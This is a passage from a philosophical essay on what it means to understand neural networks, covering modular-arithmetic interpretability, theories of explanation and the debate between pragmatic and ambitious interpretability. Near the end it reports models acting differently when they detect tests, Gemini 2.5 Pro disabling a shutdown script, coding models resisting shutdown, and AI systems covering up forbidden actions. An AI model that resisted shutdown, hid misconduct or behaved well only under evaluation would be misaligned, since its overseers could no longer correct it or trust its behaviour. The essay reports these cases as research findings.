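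The networks can work with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, because adding or subtracting eight moves a number almost exactly a whole number of turns around the circle. A neuron with this frequency that responds to 37 will therefore also respond to 29 and 45. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the answer is the number that belongs to all of them. This is why 45 scored well on frequency 14 in the table but was not the network's answer.

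McCracken and colleagues tested this description on networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs, and on prime and composite moduli. Replacing the neurons in the first layer with fitted waves generally left accuracy unchanged. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. For modulus 66, which has smaller factors, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. The pattern may extend to very different designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures also groks and combines periodic features.

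The description covers both clocks and pizzas because it omits how a network combines its inputs, so an engineer cannot use it to predict which pairs will fail if only one circle is left. It does make predictions that could have turned out wrong, such as the number of frequencies, and is therefore not an empty pattern that fits everything. The evidence for it came from looking inside many networks and replacing their parts, so it builds on causal accounts instead of competing with them. It remains a conjecture for groups between simple clock arithmetic and rearrangements.

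### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

These accounts differ in scope and detail, so a common measure of how much each contributes would help. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an account of a network's mechanism to prove that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. Running the network on every possible input also proves this and gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is long and requires no understanding.

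Gross and colleagues worked with small transformers whose task is to output the largest of several numbers. A transformer that reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. If we know that it works by paying the most attention to the largest number and copying it, we can check, for each of the 64 × 64 pairs, that the larger number attracts enough extra attention, then separately check that the network copies each number correctly. This takes a few thousand checks instead of millions, but we have to assume the worst about every detail we skipped, so the accuracy we can prove will be lower than the true one.

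A better account can therefore shorten the proof or bring the guaranteed accuracy closer to the real figure. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence for both. Using more knowledge of the mechanism produced more efficient proofs, and the tightness of the guarantee indicated how faithful an account was. They also had difficulty with the many small irregularities in trained networks that have no apparent pattern. A proof that assumes the worst about each of them soon guarantees very little.

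In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to the pizza networks and found that the earlier accounts left one step unexplained. Averaging the inputs gives half the required angle, which the neurons then double. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, but by this measure that does not explain how it happens.

Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron's wave has a starting angle φ on the input side and twice that angle, 2φ, on the output side. The starting angles are spread around the full circle. Adding up the neurons is then like finding the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one rectangle for each neuron. The exact area is

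∫ R[cos((x + y)/2 + φ)] cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(x + y − z)

where R turns negative numbers into zero and φ runs over the whole circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. He and colleagues found the same doubled angles in their own networks, and describe the result as a majority vote in which the errors of individual neurons cancel.

With a modulus of 59 there are 3,481 pairs, so checking 512 neurons on each takes about 1.8 million evaluations. The rectangles give a bound on the error in far fewer steps, a number roughly proportional to 512 + 59 = 571. But Yip and colleagues required only that the guaranteed error be smaller than the quantity the neurons compute, which is a weak standard. A bound of that kind supports their interpretation without proving that the network always adds correctly.

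By this measure, someone who can answer questions about a network only by running it can prove how well it performs only by trying every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they favour explanations with several virtues at once, including accuracy and simplicity. But a computer can check a short proof without anyone understanding it. The measure also concerns how well the intact network performs, so it doesn't directly count knowledge of what would happen if someone changed a part.

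### Which account answers which question

| Question | Kind of account | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network output 37 for 100 + 50? | Causal | Its scores on five circles add up to the most at 37. |
| What if someone deletes the sines and cosines of all five frequencies? | Causal | It does worse than even guessing. |
| Why these five frequencies? | Causal, with a mathematical proof for simpler networks | Probably because the random starting weights favoured them. |
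| Why waves and not some other method? | Mathematical, with a causal premise about training | In networks of a certain form, only waves give the largest margin. |
| Why do networks with different designs resemble one another? | Unifying | They all narrow down the answer with approximate cosets. |

A large language model may do some of its arithmetic in a similar way. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that other researchers have observed similar wave-like features in large pre-trained models. But modular addition is an unusually favourable case. Researchers knew the right answer for every input before they trained the network, and they could test all 12,769 pairs. They could also use the existing mathematics of circles and waves to work out what to look for, whereas nobody has equivalent mathematics for sarcasm or legal advice.

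Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists could treat exactly before they understood heavier atoms. But they also expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, so lessons may not transfer in either direction. Even for a small network like this one, McCracken and colleagues could not say how many neurons are needed for each frequency, despite years of study by several research groups.

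## Can someone understand a model without being able to explain it?

Researchers needed years to explain how small networks add two numbers. People who use a large language model every day have no such explanation of it, yet many can predict which wording of a request will work. If this is a kind of understanding, then understanding a model does not require an explanation, causal or otherwise.

In "Understanding Without Explanation", published posthumously in 2009, Peter Lipton argued that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits a person gains from an explanation, not with the explanation itself, and listed four: knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility and unification. Someone who gains the same knowledge in another way would therefore understand without an explanation. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*,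 compares this to getting heat without burning wood.

Lipton gave an example of each benefit. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it seems to go backwards for some weeks. Someone who watches a moving model of the solar system can see that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside, but may still be unable to put it into words. A scientist who is expert at running a complicated machine may know what makes it behave as it does without being able to say.

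Lipton's example of understanding necessity is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. These predictions contradict each other, so the rate of fall cannot depend on weight. Lipton thought this argument gives us understanding without explaining why weight makes no difference.

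Lipton's example of possibility is a boxing match in which Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round. Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. A spectator who knows only about the deal understands something about why Able won, since Able would have won even without the lucky punch. For unification, Lipton drew on Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists learn from model solutions to standard problems. They come to recognize new problems as similar without being able to say what the similarity is.

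Most of these people still know something about causes. The person watching the planets and the expert at the machine have tacit causal knowledge, which they cannot express, and Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit. The spectator knows about a backup cause, and someone who follows Galileo's argument can rule out a cause. So the examples are better evidence that people can understand without explanations than that they can understand without knowing about causes.

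### Can you grasp an explanation that you cannot state?

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, rejects even the first of these conclusions. He holds that you understand why something happens if and only if you grasp a correct explanation of it, and that you can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words. On his view, the person who watched the model planets has grasped the usual explanation but can't state it.

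Galileo's argument relies on the intuition that a rope between two stones does not affect how they fall. If that intuition is part of the correct physical explanation, Strevens says, people who follow the argument have grasped part of it. If it is not, they only have the impression of understanding, like creationists who believe that a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. He thinks the boxing spectator has the wrong explanation.

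Khalifa accepts that Lipton's people understand something, but argues that explanation is still the ideal, because in every such case a reasonably good explanation would provide the same understanding and more. A spectator who knows about the deal and the punch understands the result better than one who knows only about the deal. Khalifa also imagines Dan, who can start and stop an oscillator with a switch but has no words for either, and Emily, who can do the same and describe it. Emily knows everything that Dan knows, and also which words refer to which causes. Someone might object that the words add nothing to her understanding. Khalifa replies that explaining would then not require words either, and Dan could explain the device by flipping the switch in front of an audience.

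In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) doubts that knowing an explanation is always best. He describes a student who has memorized that the acceleration of a falling body depends on the forces acting on it and not on its mass. Someone who has worked through Galileo's argument seems to understand the matter better. Khalifa holds that such a student understands a little and would understand more by learning more of the explanation. Strevens would say that the student knows the explanation without grasping it.

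Strevens and Lipton disagree partly about the word "explanation", since both accept that the person watching the model knows why Mars seems to reverse. Khalifa's claim matters more for neural networks. By a "reasonably good" explanation he means, among other things, one that is not superhumanly demanding. Such explanations exist for planets and boxing matches, but may not exist for much of what a large network does. If the shortest correct account of a chatbot's answer mentions hundreds of thousands of neurons, an experienced user's inarticulate sense of how the chatbot tends to behave could be better than any explanation a person could understand.

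### Knowing what depends on what

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, separates understanding from explanation differently. He argues that a person understands a whole phenomenon or system, such as a subway, by grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, and that their understanding improves as the model becomes more accurate or comprehensive. Causation is one kind of dependence, but he allows for others. For example, Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but many philosophers would not call his death a cause of her widowhood.

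Such a model can improve without providing an explanation. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and happens to be about 400 times as far away, so the two look almost the same size from the Earth. Generations of astronomers suspected a connection. Learning that the two apparent sizes are independent improves our understanding of them, and Dellsén thinks that Galileo's argument helps us in the same way. He also considers a constant of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetic forces. If nothing explains its value, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than those still looking for an explanation.

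In a third type of case, a model explains something other than what it helps us understand. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can orbit an atom's nucleus only at certain distances. This explained why atoms give off light of only certain wavelengths, but Bohr assumed the fixed orbits without explaining them. Physicists still credit him with improving our understanding of the atom. Those who think understanding requires explanation could insist that he improved only our understanding of the light. Dellsén admits they could say this but considers it a drawback of their view.

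Discoveries about independence are common in work on networks. Learning that neuron C in the toy network is idle does not explain any output, but we then know we can ignore it. The network that adds modulo 113 used frequency 14 and not 15. Because 113 is prime, one can relabel the numbers so that addition is preserved and either frequency becomes the other, so nothing about the task favours 14. Someone who knows this will not search the arithmetic for a reason why the network used 14.

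I think Dellsén's account fits Lipton's examples best, because it lets us credit these people with some understanding without first settling what an explanation is. It also implies that they understand only as far as they are right about what depends on what, and the same is true of people who say they have a feel for a language model.

### A feel for the model

Suppose someone builds the two-neuron network into a box with two switches and a lamp. A child who plays with it for a minute will learn that the lamp comes on when exactly one switch is on. She may not be able to state the rule, but if you set one switch, she can correctly predict how flipping the other will affect the lamp. Her knowledge is tacit and causal, like that of the expert at the machine. But she doesn't know what would happen if you cut the wire from neuron B, because she has only changed the inputs.

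An experienced user of a chatbot is in much the same position. To count as tacit understanding, her sense of the model should let her predict the effects of untried changes to a prompt more accurately than someone who always guesses the model's usual answer. This would be causal knowledge in Woodward's sense, since rewording a prompt is an intervention. It is also close to the skill on which Henk de Regt bases his theory of understanding. But she would know only how the output depends on the prompt, not how it depends on the activations.

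People easily confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Ordinary English contributes to this confusion because "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

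Researchers also rely on pictures of what happens inside a network. These can help in the same way as the model of the solar system. Claude represents character counts along a twisting curve, for instance, and a drawing of the curve makes it obvious that Claude represents 42 and 43 in similar ways. But the curve needs six dimensions, so points that look close together in a two-dimensional drawing may be far apart in the network. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a "folk understanding bias", in which simple explanations of complex things make people feel that they truly understand them.

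A model of the solar system is instructive because it changes when the orbits change. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, do not always change when the network does. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Julius Adebayo and others found in 2018 that such maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Such a map cannot reveal much about what the network had learned.

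Physicists explain Boyle's law with a model of gases that sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens considers such a model correct if those forces really make no difference to what it explains. By this standard, a toy network helps us understand a language model only if the features it leaves out make no difference to the behaviour we want to explain. Being skilled at using the toy network doesn't show that it meets this condition. Kelp imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. She can extend the story and correct small errors in it, but she doesn't understand elephants any better.

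### Zips and can openers

The creationists, the inventor of the elephant story and the experienced user may all feel that they understand. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that this feeling is a poor guide to whether they do, because it often comes from overconfidence and hindsight. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims tacit understanding, since someone who can't explain what they understand has little other evidence to offer.

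Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on this in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

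People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as the names of capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. If the exercise had just made people more modest, their ratings should have dropped about equally for everything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may overestimate themselves partly because they feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

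These results suggest that people with only a shallow grasp of a mechanism will often feel that they have a deep one, but they do not refute Lipton. A person who cannot describe how a zip works may still know what a missing tooth would do to it, and a test that asks for a written explanation will not detect that knowledge. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that people wrongly assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. Lipton's own example could produce this illusion, since someone who has watched the Earth overtake Mars could come away thinking that they also know why the Earth moves faster.

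### Convincing labels for networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers face the same danger when they read a plausible label for a neuron or feature, so they often score labels automatically instead of relying on their own impressions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed so that few neurons are active at once, is a typical case. Another language model described the texts that most activated each of 100 neurons. Using only that description, it then tried to sort 20 new examples into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width.

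Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether scores of this kind depend on what a network has learned. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They copied each model and replaced the copy's weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and random versions and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they checked whether the language model could use it to recognize which words activated the feature.

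The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so it could not consistently recognize any word. Labels in this control scored close to chance.

Some of the labels show what went wrong. One feature from a random network was labelled as being about tasks, responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional setting, but the active word in all of the examples that activated it most was "tasks". Another, labelled as being about adjectives of size, was active for the word "small". A random network has no concept of work or size, but it passes on traces of the word it received, and an autoencoder can find them. The labels were not false, since they predicted fairly well when the features would be active,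 but they don't show that the network had learned anything.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate labels. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer. So the autoencoders found something extra in the trained models that the average label score did not reflect. For *Sparse Transformer*, it would also be useful to compare the trained model with the same sparse design before training.

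*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the language model, fixing some of the autoencoder's components at or near random starting values and training the rest.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
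| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling for causal accounts because it involves interventions. Researchers can apparently edit a model about as well through features that stay close to random as through fully learned ones, so a successful edit does not establish that the model itself uses the features involved.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design recovered 43%.

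### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without allowing for those that would pass by chance.

For networks, they propose running the same analysis on many random copies. If B is the number of random copies, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

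p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network. If 12 do, p is 13 ÷ 101, or about 0.13, which is too high for most scientists to rule out chance.

They applied this test to probes that read from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. With 1,000 sentences, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish the trained network from the 100 random ones at any layer, although the later layers showed a trend toward a difference. For probes that read parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Much of the information is already in the words and is preserved by random layers, so a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would wrongly attribute it to training.

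### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

A more direct way to test understanding is to ask people what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. In the first phase, the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the new answer. In the second, the predictor also gets an explanation of the original answer, which counts as useful if accuracy goes up.

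*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design with both people and language models as predictors. Several language models explain their own answers, and the people see a sample of the explanations from GPT-4, the most advanced of these models. People are told to predict the model's answer rather than give the answer they think is correct. This matters because capable models are often right, so someone who knows the subject can predict many answers without understanding anything about the model. Explanations also have less room to improve predictions when many are already correct.

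The design follows a 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, which used human participants to test five methods of explaining text and table classifiers. Very few cases showed clear evidence that an explanation improved people's predictions. People's ratings of the explanations also did not predict which ones would help. These results illustrate Trout's objection that an explanation can satisfy people without improving their predictions.

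*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at harder cases, in which a language model has made a mistake or done something unusual and then explains itself. The predictors were five other language models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not improve the predictors' performance. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific statements about what would have changed the answer, and many of the statements were wrong. People might respond differently, but the illusion of explanatory depth gives little reason to think they would be harder to mislead.

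Researchers could also use the first phase, in which nobody gets an explanation, to look for tacit understanding. They could compare people who have used a model for months with newcomers who know the subject equally well. If the experienced users were better at predicting the effects of unfamiliar changes, they would understand something about what the model's answers depend on, even if none of them could say what it was.

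## Does understanding depend on who asks and for what purpose?

An experienced user knows how to word a request, and an engineer knows which part of a model to repair. Either could know everything their own work requires and still be unable to do the other's. Some philosophers conclude that understanding a thing always means understanding it well enough to answer a certain question or do a certain job.

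Bas van Fraassen developed the best-known theory of this kind in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question don't fully determine what the person is asking. A complete question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, together with the topic.
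- The relevance relation fixes which kinds of fact can count as a reason.

An answer has the form "the topic, rather than the alternatives, because A". It is correct only if the topic and A are true, the alternatives are false, and A stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class.

CLIP mistook the apple for the product named on its paper label. The label explains why CLIP named that product rather than a toaster. It doesn't fully explain why CLIP named that product rather than an apple, because the picture also showed an apple. To explain that, we need to add that some of CLIP's neurons respond to a thing's written name as well as to its appearance. The right answer also depends on the relevance relation. A researcher who studies mechanisms wants to know about the neurons, while a developer collecting new training data wants to know what in the old data made written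 names so informative.

Choosing a contrast also makes an explanation shorter. Millions of weights contributed to CLIP's answer, but most of them would have contributed in much the same way without the label. Researchers who swap activations between images of a labelled and an unlabelled apple look only for what makes the two answers differ.

Van Fraassen thought that a shadow could explain a tower's height. In his story, a man builds a tower on the spot where he killed the woman he loved, and makes it tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he first declared his love. Most critics reply that the man's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and that the wish came before the tower.

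Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more general objection in 1987. Since van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, almost any truth could explain any other. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day, and takes the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. A true description of the planets at Kennedy's birth could then count as an excellent answer.

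Van Fraassen can reply that scientific explanations must draw on accepted science, which excludes astrology. This reply works for the Kennedy example, but there is little accepted science about which facts inside a network are relevant to its answers. Some researchers took attention weights to be relevant until others changed the weights and got the same output. The questioner's purpose determines which question to ask, but it can't make the idle neuron C relevant to the toy network's output.

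### Seeing what follows without calculating

Henk de Regt emphasizes skill more. He and Dennis Dieks proposed two criteria, which *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) sets out. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations".

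The kinetic theory of gases meets the second criterion for anyone who can picture it. If you heat a gas in a sealed container, its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. You need an equation only to calculate how much the pressure rises.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it absurd that the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space, but later physicists used the idea with ease. In his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt uses such cases to argue that scientists value different qualities in a theory, depending on their skills. Some want a theory they can visualize, while others want causes or unifying principles. On this view, causal accounts are one of several good tools for understanding.

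By de Regt's test, the full list of a language model's weights is an unintelligible theory of the model. It implies everything the model will do, but nobody can see those consequences without running the calculation. This neatly explains why people who have all the numbers still don't understand the network. The account of how Claude breaks lines does much better, because someone who knows it can see at once that lowering the stored character count will make the model fit more words on the line. The scaling law for loss also passes, though it only lets people foresee that bigger models will predict text better.

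To pass the test for a whole language model, a group of people would have to predict, before anyone ran the model, which behaviour a new instruction or a new batch of training data would make more common, and say roughly why. Researchers can do this for a few behaviours. We also have no reason to expect the same answer for every group, since a specialist can infer a lot from a drawing of a twisting curve that may mean nothing to a judge or a doctor.

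A false theory can pass this test if people can easily draw consequences from it. For example, the compression theory of why networks do well on new data was highly intelligible, but experiments contradicted it. De Regt therefore also requires explanations to fit the evidence and be consistent.

In 2024 de Regt, Kristian Barman and two other colleagues proposed a benchmark for understanding in both people and machines. According to *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), the benchmark uses what-questions, why-questions and what-if questions, and the abilities to answer all three kinds together make up understanding. For the network that adds modulo 113, one could ask which frequencies it uses, why it answered 37, and what would happen without frequency 14.

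*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* extends the idea to technology and relies mainly on what-if questions, on the grounds that anyone who can answer them can also answer the other two kinds. That seems doubtful, because the child with two switches and a lamp can say what would happen if she flipped a switch, but not why. The paper is more convincing on context. A nurse needs to know whether a model's advice would change if the patient were older, and an engineer needs to know what would happen if someone removed a layer. Neither set of questions is the only correct test of understanding the model.

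### Simplifications that are false but useful

Because de Regt ties understanding to use, he can allow false theories to provide it. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he argues that the crucial condition is that a theory be intelligible rather than true, so idealized and even fictional models can help.

Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik defended similar views in 2017. Elgin thinks a false model can be "true enough" if it draws attention to a feature it shares with the real thing and their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. Potochnik thinks that because people have limited minds and live in a complicated world, scientists may ignore causes that affect the outcome in order to bring out one causal pattern. Strevens is stricter, since he accepts a false assumption only where the truth would make no difference to what is being explained.

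Suppose both inputs to the two-neuron network are on in only 1% of cases. The statement "the output is 1 when any input is on" is then right 99% of the time. It is easier to remember than the exact rule and good enough for guessing the next output. But someone who relied on it would have no reason to think that neuron B does anything. They would also be wrong whenever both inputs were on, and those might be the only cases that mattered if the network controlled a safety valve.

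A short explanation of a model can be right in every case. For example, "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" is shorter than the weights of the network it describes and has no exceptions. Cynthia Rudin has argued that every explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model again. Her argument applies only when no such short description exists, which may well be the usual situation for large networks.

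A simplification misleads when people use it for a purpose it wasn't made for, or don't know when it fails. Engineers who use the ideal gas law know that it fails when a gas is close to condensing. People who say that a chatbot "just imitates its training data" seldom know when that description stops being a good guide.

### Is explainable AI looking for explanations?

Explainable AI develops tools for explaining the outputs of learned models. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that what these tools produce bears little resemblance to scientific explanation as philosophers have understood it. Páez is replying to Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, who held that complexity never makes anything unexplainable and that even Hempel's model of explanation fits neural networks. In their version, the weights and architecture take the place of Hempel's laws, and the numbers in the image take the place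 of his particular facts.

Páez considers this claim either trivial or false. If an "explanation" is whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, then every output has one and we have learned nothing. If it is a true account that somebody could actually give, then often there isn't one. Páez gives three reasons:

1. Hempel's laws have to be general, but a list of weights is just a long conjunction of particular facts, rather like a list of the bald members of a school board.
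2. Even with all the weights in view, nobody can say how they relate to meaningful features of the input.
3. Many different settings of the weights predict about equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output.

The first reason is a good objection to using Hempel's model, though it doesn't affect causal theories that don't rely on laws. The second accurately describes what is currently known about most large networks, but it is less true of the small ones that researchers have analyzed in detail. The third is mistaken. The training data may not determine the weights, but anyone who has the file containing a trained network's weights can read them. The problem Páez describes affects only people without that file, such as the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

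The better part of Páez's case concerns what the tools do. Some identify which features of an input made a difference to one prediction. Others replace the model *f* with a simpler surrogate *M*, such as a short decision tree, so that *M*(*x*) is close to *f*(*x*) for most inputs. A surrogate is strictly false of the model, so it can't be an explanation if explanations have to be true, but it may be true enough for a user. Páez would therefore replace "explainable" with "understandable" and judge people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it.

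This standard suits a doctor who has to decide when to overrule a diagnostic program. But people can only observe success in the conditions they have met so far. A doctor might work well with a program for years because her patients resemble its training data, and have no warning if her patients change.

### The practical turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied a similar standard to its own research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI. The team would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including just reading what a model writes while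 it reasons.

The team's two main reasons were that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as acting differently during tests, and that the ambitious programme had made disappointing progress. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not clearly show what the first part was doing. Another is that networks seem to have some clear structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The team is willing to ignore or put limits on the messy part, the kind of simplification Potochnik defends.

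Its main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. More elaborate methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

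Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. But the team acknowledges that the direction it subtracted might have carried something related to misbehaviour itself, so removing it could have caused some of the 8%, though the team doubts that this happened. It also reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. The team would need to know what each direction does to tell which one reveals how the model would act outside a test.

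In a second case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without any work on its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and learned that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers suspected from its written reasoning that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. This is a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, supported by an intervention on the prompt. It doesn't cover every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

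The third piece of evidence was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations, but they learned little from better scores about what the method was good for. They learned more by testing their prediction that a classifier built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has any information about a given person.

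Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now favours research likely to affect safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who only read a model's written reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. The team still does basic science, but now also studies models at levels of description above their smallest components.

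### Reaching the target without understanding

The best-known reply to Google DeepMind came four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao. Gao argues that when people repair a program by changing settings until it works, the repair can easily fail. People who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it, and future models will differ from present ones in many ways. Gao also argues that ambitious research can be tested objectively, because researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. A 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas circuits for comparable behaviours in models trained to have few connections need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

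These new models were built to be easy to interpret, though, so the comparison favors the new method. By Gao's own account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects instead to letting a chosen measurement alone decide which projects continue. Research can teach us about a model without improving the measurement, and vice versa. If only the measurement counts, work on a model's internals has to compete with simpler methods that never look inside, and work that produces only understanding will die out. Yogesh's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. These descriptions may be useful, but the describing model can make up thoughts that the activations don't contain.

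Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some tests and miss real deception. The team recommends asking repeatedly how a method could do well on a proxy without achieving the real goal. It also points out that a proxy can measure understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it. More generally, researchers can test a hypothesis by predicting the effect of a new intervention and checking the result.

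That answers Yogesh for proxies of this kind, because a person can't reliably predict the effects of new interventions without understanding something about what depends on what. It does not help when the proxy is just a lower rate of some bad behaviour. Christopher Potts of Stanford also gives some reason to keep funding research that has no target. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical benefits that came from studying networks' internals, including better architectures that followed the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns.

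### What different uses require

If purposes set the standard, we should be able to say how much each purpose demands. Four uses of interpretability come up repeatedly:

| Use | What someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which activations accompany bad behaviour |
| Repair | What to change, and what else the change will affect |
| Forecasting the effects of training | How a change in the data or method would change the finished model |
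| Assurance | That nothing in the model will cause the bad behaviour in any situation that matters |

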